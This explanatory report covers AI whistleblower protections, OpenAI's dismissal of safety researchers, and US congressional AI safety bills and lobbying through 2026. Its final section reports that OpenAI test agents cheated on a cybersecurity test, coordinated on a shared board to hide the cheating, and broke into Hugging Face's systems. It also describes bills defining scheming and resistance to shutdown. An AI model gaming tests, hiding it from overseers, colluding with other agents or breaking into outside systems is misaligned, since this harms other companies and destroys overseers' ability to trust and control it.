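### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, had published the Right to Warn letter in June 2024. It also said that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity. The letter, which Saunders attached to his written testimony, asked companies to commit to four things:

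- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- They would give current and former employees a way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, with anonymity that the employees could verify.
- They would support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
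- They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already done much of what the first request asked. The last request is the most contentious, because an employee and a company will often disagree about whether a process has failed. Saunders himself told the senators that OpenAI's technology was a target for foreign spies, a good reason for a company to keep some secrets. The letter partly addressed this concern by accepting that employees should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed, and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

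OpenAI later published its internal rules. Under the October 2024 version, OpenAI (2024), staff had a responsibility to speak up about suspected misconduct. The January 2026 revision, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), also covers the safety and social effects of the company's technology, offers anonymous channels and forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls it the most comprehensive policy of its kind among the leading AI companies. AIWI had given OpenAI detailed suggestions, so it was partly judging its own advice. The policy is not a law, and OpenAI can revise it again.

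### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced a bill to close the gap on 15 May 2025. The text of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) names five cosponsors: Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The tracking service BillTrack50 also lists Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat. A companion bill appeared in the House the same day. Blackburn, Hawley and Klobuchar had questioned the witnesses in September 2024, but Blumenthal, who chaired that hearing, is not on either list. The bill closely follows the witnesses' requests, though Grassley had begun pressing OpenAI about its contracts before they testified.

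The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal technology comparable to the most advanced AI of the time.

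They would not have to be right, as long as their belief was reasonable. Saunders's complaint that hundreds of people could steal GPT-4 would fit the last category well.

The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and Congress, and to supervisors or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or the public. It would have covered Saunders's testimony to the subcommittee but not his podcast interview.

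A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the worker could take the case to a federal court, with a jury. The worker would have to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. A successful worker would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer on $300,000 a year who was out of work for a year would get $600,000 in back pay. Many people at AI companies have equity worth more than their salary, and Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly because courts have not settled how to treat equity that an employee has not yet fully earned.

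No contract could waive these rights, including an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration. If OpenAI had cancelled a former employee's equity because she reported a danger to a Senate committee, she could have brought a claim under the bill even though she had signed the exit contract. But the bill would not stop a company from asking her to sign the contract, and someone who doesn't know the law may think its terms are binding. Gitau and colleagues recommend forbidding such clauses, as an SEC rule already does for reports to that agency.

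Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out that Congress has passed similar laws for particular industries, including nuclear energy in 1978. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the AI bill in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

Gitau and colleagues also support the bill but think the words "appropriately respond" could ruin it. A worker might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They also object that the bill leaves out breaches of state AI laws, includes no fines, and may not cover people at outside testing organisations who discover a problem at a developer.

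An employer could reasonably object that the bill is too broad. It defines AI to include most systems that learn from data, exempting only common products such as word processors, and it applies to any employer engaged in commerce. A hospital or bank that uses such a system could face claims under a law written with OpenAI in mind. A careful company would also have little idea what "appropriately respond" requires.

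The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. BillTrack50 lists that referral, made the day he introduced the bill, as the last action, and another tracker, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows no hearings or amendments. If both houses do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

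### The same engineer under the bill and under California's new law

The bill would give our engineer limited help. Skipping the test broke no federal AI law, so she would have to rely on the category for dangers. She has no specific danger to report, because the test that might have revealed one never took place, so she would need other evidence, such as an earlier model's results or a biologist's warning. The bill would help a colleague much more if he had run the test, found that the model could help someone make a weapon, and watched managers release it anyway.

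California's SB 53, a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026, takes a different approach by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If our engineer's employer is large enough and committed to the test in its framework, skipping the test now breaks state law. She can report that violation without having to show that the model is dangerous.

SB 53's whistleblower section covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, but not contractors or most other staff. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards.

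"Illusion" seems too strong for this example. If the engineer works on a product team and notices the missing test by chance, the new section doesn't cover her, but she can probably use California's older whistleblower law, because the company now has a legal duty that it could violate. Toner had told the subcommittee that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules", and California's law supports her point. But developers write their own frameworks, so a company that wants to avoid this kind of report can promise fewer tests, or promise them in vaguer terms.

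The federal bill would still give Californians more protection, because it covers contractors and every kind of employee and doubles back pay. But it does not cover reports of state law violations, so an engineer who reported only that her employer had violated SB 53 could not rely on it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang managed safety programmes.

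OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust. After they published a letter in their defence, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

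The researchers gave separate accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. His letter with Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood.

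Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning open to monitoring. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruitment and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

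On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the three fired researchers, calling them "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They requested answers by 13 November. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

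The researchers may have used disappearing messages to hide something, but many people use that setting routinely, and it makes either side's account harder to check. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, especially after a serious security failure, and it may have good reasons not to publish personnel details. But outsiders cannot tell from its public statements whether it enforced a clear rule or punished people for working closely with its critics.

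*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), argues that OpenAI promised to share information with outside evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for evaluators less than three weeks before the dismissals. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but a company can welcome evaluators and still restrict what its staff may send them. Koch also co-wrote both analyses that call for a stronger federal bill, so the three pieces are not independent opinions.

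If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had been in force, the researchers could have filed a complaint with the Department of Labor, and an arbitration agreement could not have kept them out of court. If they had shown that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. That process could have produced documents and sworn evidence about why the company dismissed them.

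They might have failed at the first step, however. The bill protects reports only to government bodies and to certain people inside the company, and METR and Redwood Research are private organisations. Balesni's conversations with directors and executives might qualify if he had warned them of a specific danger, but he says OpenAI objected to how much he spoke to outside safety groups. Wang's dispute about an email account may not involve a protected report. SB 53 would probably not help with the conversations outside OpenAI either, since it also protects reports to public authorities and managers. The Right to Warn letter had asked companies to let employees take concerns to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", which describes METR well, but neither the bill nor SB 53 includes that request.

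The bill fits another dispute at OpenAI better. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. If she had warned her superiors of a specific danger to public safety, the bill would have protected that warning, and a court could have decided whether it contributed to her dismissal.

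## What did Congress do with the testimony, and what did companies lobby for?

Besides whistleblower protection, the witnesses wanted developers to disclose more about their models, outsiders to test those models, and the government to hire people who understood them. Some also wanted a new oversight body, licences for the riskiest work and clearer liability for harm. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on AI safety.

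Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed much of this in September 2023, a year before the hearing, in an outline for an AI law known as the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of a hearing that month shows that Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. Saunders and Harris later endorsed the framework by name, and Toner and Mitchell made proposals that overlapped with it.

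### How the proposals would work

Licensing was the framework's most ambitious part. A company would need a licence to develop general-purpose models as powerful as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, it would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report accidents. Kennedy asked what good licensing would do. According to Hendrix's transcript, Harris compared it to licensing in law and medicine, where people who break their profession's code can lose the right to practise.

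A licence would let a regulator stop a careless company before anyone got hurt, but someone would have to write the code that licensed companies must follow. Harris suggested that it should forbid systems that harm people, discriminate or give harmful advice. No chatbot on the market could have met that standard every time, so a workable code would need to specify how much testing is enough and how many failures are acceptable. Toner's six proposals, which she called "light touch", did not include licences.

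The framework would put an independent oversight body in charge of licensing and allow it to audit companies. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, doubted that the government could regulate an industry without experts comparable to the industry's own. Mitchell thought the government could hire them, even though technology companies were offering million-dollar packages. She also suggested that officials could work inside a company under a confidentiality agreement. Harris wanted higher government pay. Toner said salaries were only part of the problem. She knew people who wanted to work for the government but found its hiring processes "impossible", and those who got in had to use very old computers.

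Saunders wanted a law requiring third-party testing, done by people who do not work for a model's developer, before and after release, with the results shared. Toner wanted the government to help build a profession of AI auditors. A few weeks before the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models. Senator Alex Padilla asked how Congress could judge whether that was working. Toner said it would be hard to tell from outside, since she expected much of the testing to happen in private. She advised Congress to keep asking the institute whether it had enough access, money and staff.

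The framework's transparency rules covered the limits of AI models, researchers' access to data, and ways to show that AI had made something. Harris described several of these methods to Kennedy. A company can put a visible label on a picture, but anyone can crop it out. The company can also hide a pattern in the pixels, which is harder to remove, or keep a digital fingerprint of the picture in a database so that others can recognise copies.

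Liability law decides who pays when an AI system causes harm. If a clinic buys a chatbot that a small firm built on a large developer's model, and the chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug, the patient could blame any of the three companies. Toner said existing law made it very unclear how to divide responsibility along such a chain, and that software security, the usual comparison, was not an encouraging precedent. The framework would let individuals sue, and both senators, as former state attorneys general, wanted state officials to have enforcement powers too.

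Clear liability would give companies a reason to be careful without a regulator having to foresee every danger. It would work less well for the catastrophes Saunders worried about, because no company could pay for the damage from an engineered epidemic. That limitation is the best reason to also have rules that apply before release.

### What became of the framework

At the September 2024 hearing, Blumenthal said he hoped the text of a bill would be available "very, very shortly", but he and Hawley did not introduce the whole framework as a bill before that Congress ended in January 2025. They had introduced one piece of it as a bill in June 2023, before publishing the framework. That bill would have made clear that Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, does not protect companies from lawsuits over what their AI generates. In December 2023,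 Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a much narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Senate, 2025). It would cover models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which only very large training runs reach. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. A company that refused or released a model without complying would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.

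The testers would try to get models to misbehave, with methods at least as strong as those they expected attackers to use. They would collect data on the risk of several kinds of incident, including "loss-of-control" scenarios, in which a system breaks its operators' rules or resists shutdown, and "scheming behavior", in which it deceives them. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including standards and licensing requirements. It would also draw up options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

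The bill does not require a model to pass the tests before release. If a developer gave the department everything it asked for, and testers found that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the department would send the developer a report and could recommend safeguards. But the developer would have met its legal duty by cooperating, so it could still release the model. The public might not hear about the danger, because the bill provides for classified tests and does not require the department to publish the reports. The bill falls far short of the licence in the framework and only partly meets Saunders's request for shared results.

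The bill would be stronger than a test before release in one respect, because a developer's duty to take part begins when it takes steps to start a training run. The department could therefore ask about experimental models like those that attacked Hugging Face. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no later action.

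Durbin and Hawley introduced a liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, at the same time. It would treat AI systems as products, so a developer could be liable for a careless design or a failure to warn users of a danger, much as a carmaker can be. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue. Developers would face damages rather than a fixed daily fine. A business that uses someone else's AI could also be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

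The new liability rules could have helped the patient in the example sue the developer over its model's design. They would have been less useful to a regulator worried about a model that had not yet hurt anyone. Together, the two 2025 bills covered testing and liability, but neither would have created the independent oversight body or the licences that Harris and the framework's sponsors wanted.

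### How much of this came from the hearing?

The framework was released in 2023, so it can't have come from the 2024 testimony, and its main supporters did not need the witnesses to convince them. Even Durbin, who told Harris he had been hoping to hear him praise the framework, was already an ally. Blumenthal had called Durbin's support "invaluable" a year earlier.

The 2025 evaluation bill came after the hearing and has the same two sponsors, but its text does not mention the hearing, the witnesses or OpenAI. Announcing the bill, Blumenthal said that AI companies had "rushed to market" with unsafe products that often lacked basic testing, according to the press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. This resembles what Saunders and Toner said, but Blumenthal had already made a similar charge in his opening statement at the 2024 hearing, before any witness spoke, when he said companies were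 "cutting corners".

The bill's definition of scheming also resembles something Saunders said, since both describe AI that hides its behaviour from the people supervising it. But many researchers were writing about this danger by 2025, so the senators' staff could have found the idea elsewhere. If the testimony had strongly shaped the bill, the bill would probably also include the oversight body and the public information that Saunders asked for.

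About two weeks before Durbin and Hawley introduced the liability bill, a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Hawley heard from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths. That testimony is a more likely trigger for the bill than the 2024 hearing, where Durbin heard Harris argue for liability, though the earlier hearing could also have had some influence.

Congress did legislate on one harm raised at the September 2024 hearing, fake nude pictures of real people. The Take It Down Act, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. But Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced the bill in June 2024, before the hearing.

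The witnesses gave sworn testimony supporting a position the senators already held. This may have helped keep attention on the issue, though that is hard to measure. The strongest evidence that the testimony had a direct effect is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which closely matches the witnesses' requests and was not part of the framework as Blumenthal described it in 2023.

### The push of September 2026

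The Senate's most serious negotiations were already under way when new events added to the pressure for a law in September 2026. That month, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, and a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their evaluation bill. In the part of their letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they said that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The 2024 witnesses had made a similar argument about industry-led evaluations, but the senators based theirs on the recent attacks.

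The most powerful negotiators were Senate majority leader John Thune, Klobuchar, and Cruz, who by then chaired the Commerce Committee, and they were working on a different bill. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that their proposal would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it thought unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

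Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the penalties were also unclear because the negotiators had not published a text.

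This went further than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in an important way, because a bad test result could stop a release. It was also closer to what Saunders had recommended. He had told the senators that the law should set requirements in advance and apply them once tests showed a model had dangerous abilities. Without such rules, he said, a company might already have billions of dollars invested in a system when somebody raised a safety concern.

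The talks produced no agreement before the election. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far to go. They argued over who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it. They also argued over state laws, since the proposal would stop states from enforcing their own rules on some of the same risks. In late September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

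Other members had their own bills, and there were dozens in the two houses by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Some addressed requests the 2024 witnesses had made. For example, one Senate proposal would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking by those agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

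Two senators tried to bypass the committees by asking for unanimous consent. Kennedy, who had questioned Harris about licensing in 2024, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls a "kill switch" bill. The Senate blocked it. At the end of the month, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection defeats such a request, so these outcomes don't show how many votes either bill would have won.

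In the House, Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) also proposed a mandatory kill switch. Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) and Jay Obernolte (R-California) promoted a broader bill, the Frontier Act. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before it left for a six-week recess, so even a quick agreement in the Senate would not have produced a law that autumn.

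### Lobbyists who change "shall" to "may"

Harris told the senators in 2024 that the companies' public support for regulation did not match their lobbying. Drawing on his work with a California campaign group, he said industry lobbyists would ask legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may". He said they sometimes acted through trade groups and sometimes for named companies.

Changing one word in a bill, from *shall* to *may*, can undo a law. If a bill says that a developer *shall* test a model before release, skipping the test breaks the law. Changing the word to *may* only allows the developer to do what it could already do. Harris said bills from groups like his sometimes went through many rounds of weakening because their sponsors heard that a bolder version would not pass.

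Harris did not name a company or a bill when he told this story, and he was describing people who had opposed his own proposals. California publishes each version of a bill, so readers can check when a "shall" became a "may", but not who asked for the change or why. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as giving an agency room to decide which cases to investigate. The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill meets Harris's standard, because under it developers "shall" participate.

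Harris had filed a collection of quotations in which the heads of AI companies called for regulation, but he said their lobbyists tried to kill or weaken every bill. Blumenthal said companies always claim to favour regulation, "just not that regulation".

This position isn't necessarily dishonest, since a company can want a law on dangerous models and still think a particular bill is badly written. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was unusually specific in September 2023, when he called the framework "a very strong and positive step" and supported both licences and an independent agency. At the same hearing, William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, accepted that AI in high-risk sectors might need licences but dismissed uncontrollable AGI as "science fiction". General statements in favour of rules can't show that a company is sincere; the test is whether it ever supports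 a bill that would constrain its own work.

### Would rules slow innovation and help China?

Near the end of the 2024 hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses about the two most common objections to regulation, that it would slow innovation and that it would help China. Dally had made a version of the second objection in 2023, when he said that no country or company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development and that other countries would develop AI and sell it worldwide with or without American parts. If he was right, strict American rules might only move the work elsewhere.

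Toner agreed that competition with China was important but said that companies used it as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She told Hawley that China was regulating its own AI industry quite heavily, and that it had economic problems and limited access to advanced chips. She thought it was wrong to treat China as "about to pass us at any moment". DeepSeek released a rival model four months later, which made her view of China's progress less reassuring, but her point about regulation in China did not depend on the size of the American lead.

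Saunders argued that the United States could lose its lead through carelessness. He feared both the theft of a powerful model and a major accident that would turn the public against AI, as he said the Chernobyl disaster had turned people against nuclear power. Toner thought trustworthy AI would sell better. She compared it with food, which Americans buy without worrying much about its safety because the standards are good.

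Mitchell thought a legal goal could encourage research. She cited privacy, where researchers had once assumed mathematical guarantees were impossible and then found ways to provide them. Harris said clear rules would be cheaper for companies than lawsuits under decades-old laws or different rules in each state.

These answers show that some rules cost little and may help the industry, but not that every rule the witnesses discussed would. Toner herself said that heavy-handed or poorly designed regulation can inhibit innovation. Publishing test results might take a company a few weeks of staff time, while a licensing agency with too few experts could delay a useful model for months. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous, which the tests are supposed to determine.

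### Altman in 2025, and the companies in late 2026

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee, which Cruz had chaired since January. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He favoured a single, light-touch federal approach and said complying with fifty different sets of state rules would be very difficult.

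In 2023 Altman had suggested that the government consider licensing the most capable models. A licence is a form of advance approval, so that suggestion is hard to reconcile with his answer to Cruz. Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman might still have accepted a narrow licence for very dangerous models, but he did not take the opportunity to repeat his own proposal. By then Trump had cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI and wanted the industry to move faster, so a call for licences would have been much less welcome than in 2023.

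The companies' tone changed again in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down and committed his company to giving outside evaluators access to its systems from within. Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI builds the Grok chatbot, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making similar promises, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

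On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. They agreed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Toner had asked Congress for a system of outside auditors two years earlier, so the accord marked a change in what the companies would accept. But it was another voluntary commitment, and Harris had testified at the same hearing as Toner that voluntary self-regulation does not work.

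A lawsuit that month showed one reason companies might prefer a law. According to Lau and colleagues, four paying users of AI chatbots accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating their slowdown. Competitors can get into legal trouble for agreeing to produce less, but generally not for obeying the same safety law. This supports what Toner had heard from employees who wanted outside rules to help them slow down.

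Anthropic had the most detailed position by the end of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour. This is a fair concern about the details, because large companies can afford compliance costs that might keep smaller rivals out. It is a weaker objection to rules that apply only to the few companies able to train the most advanced models.

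### Why so little passed

Blumenthal and Hawley could hold hearings in their Judiciary subcommittee, but they did not control what happened to their bill. It went to the Commerce Committee, whose chair decides when to hold a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. The chair in 2025 was Cruz, who had blocked Hawley's earlier bill and had his own proposal to let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. In 2026 Cruz said he wanted a bill on catastrophic risks, but Stan reports that he cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

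Republicans won control of the Senate in the 2024 election, so Blumenthal lost the chair of the subcommittee in January 2025. Hawley was now in the majority, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his call for new AI rules as putting him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The change of majority can't explain everything. The two senators' framework did not become a bill even though Democrats controlled the Senate when they published it. At the 2024 hearing, Klobuchar complained that Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader, was holding up two bills on AI in elections that a committee had approved.

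Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so neither party could pass an AI law alone. A bill would also have needed Trump's signature. On 14 September 2026, he said the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies, and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

The argument over state laws made a compromise harder. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies wanted one national standard, but many legislators did not want to give up state protections for a federal law that might be weak or never pass.

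Later proposals tried to combine the two. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar proposal would have blocked state rules on certain dangers, such as AI that helps people design biological weapons, and would probably have displaced parts of California's 2025 transparency law, which deals with the same kind of risk.

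States acted without waiting for Congress. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, signed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. These laws come closest to creating the outside testing profession that Toner had wanted Congress to build. They also gave California more to lose if Congress overrode its laws.

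### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The whistleblower, testing and liability bills will have to be reintroduced if they have not passed by then. The liability bill will also need a new lead Democrat, because Durbin did not run for re-election.

Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, where the evaluation bill had its only recorded action. She wants the national laboratories to test powerful models. Most of those laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, which would run the tests under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A new version of that bill should therefore have a better chance of a markup. Cantwell has also published a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier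 to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Solender reports that in September Lieu privately proposed creating a bipartisan House committee on AI if Democrats won.

Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override him. The most plausible bargain, which senators were already discussing in September 2026, is federal testing of the most advanced models in exchange for limits on state laws. Democrats can now demand stronger tests before they agree to those limits. Trump would have to accept duties that he has so far preferred to leave voluntary, but the companies that signed his accord would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring the outside audits they have already promised.

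## What have former insiders told legislators since 2024?

Former Meta employees testified to the Senate twice in 2025, mostly about social media and virtual reality. Former staff of AI developers testified in autumn 2026, first to the Senate and then to the New York City Council. By then they could cite a real case of AI escaping its developer's control.

### Meta, China and research on children

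On 9 April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Hawley chaired. She said the company began briefing Chinese officials on new technologies, including AI, in 2015, when it wanted to enter the Chinese market. She said there was "a straight line" from those briefings to reports that China was developing military AI with Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models.

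Wynn-Williams left Meta in 2017, so she had first-hand knowledge of its early dealings with China but not of Llama, which Meta released in 2023. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early version of the model. They would not have needed a briefing from Meta, because copies of that version were circulating online. The case supports Harris's 2024 warning that a company can't recall an open model better than it supports Wynn-Williams's claim of a direct link between Meta's briefings and the Chinese military's use of Llama. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and said it did not operate its services in China. It had earlier said that the researchers' use of Llama was unauthorised.

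Five months later, on 9 September, the subcommittee that had held the 2024 hearing heard from Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality (VR) products. Both said the company's lawyers had steered researchers away from finding out how many young children used the headsets and what happened to them in VR. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. According to Sattizahn, Meta ordered the researchers to erase the evidence.

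Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they were based on documents chosen to create a false picture. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022, and that privacy law requires a company to delete information from a child under 13 if it lacks a parent's consent. That could be a lawful reason to erase a recording, but it would not explain telling researchers to avoid the subject. The number of approved studies doesn't resolve the allegations either, because it excludes the studies that lawyers stopped or narrowed.

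Their claim matters for AI because most oversight proposals depend on developers having evidence for an auditor to examine. If lawyers can stop a study before it starts, an auditor with access to all of the company's files could still learn very little.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that dominated the 2026 hearings. OpenAI had been testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves.

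Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their cybersecurity skills (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it. He called the attack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 had exploited a fault in a test, and the company described that behavior as harmless. The 2026 agents worked together to do something similar, and they harmed another company.

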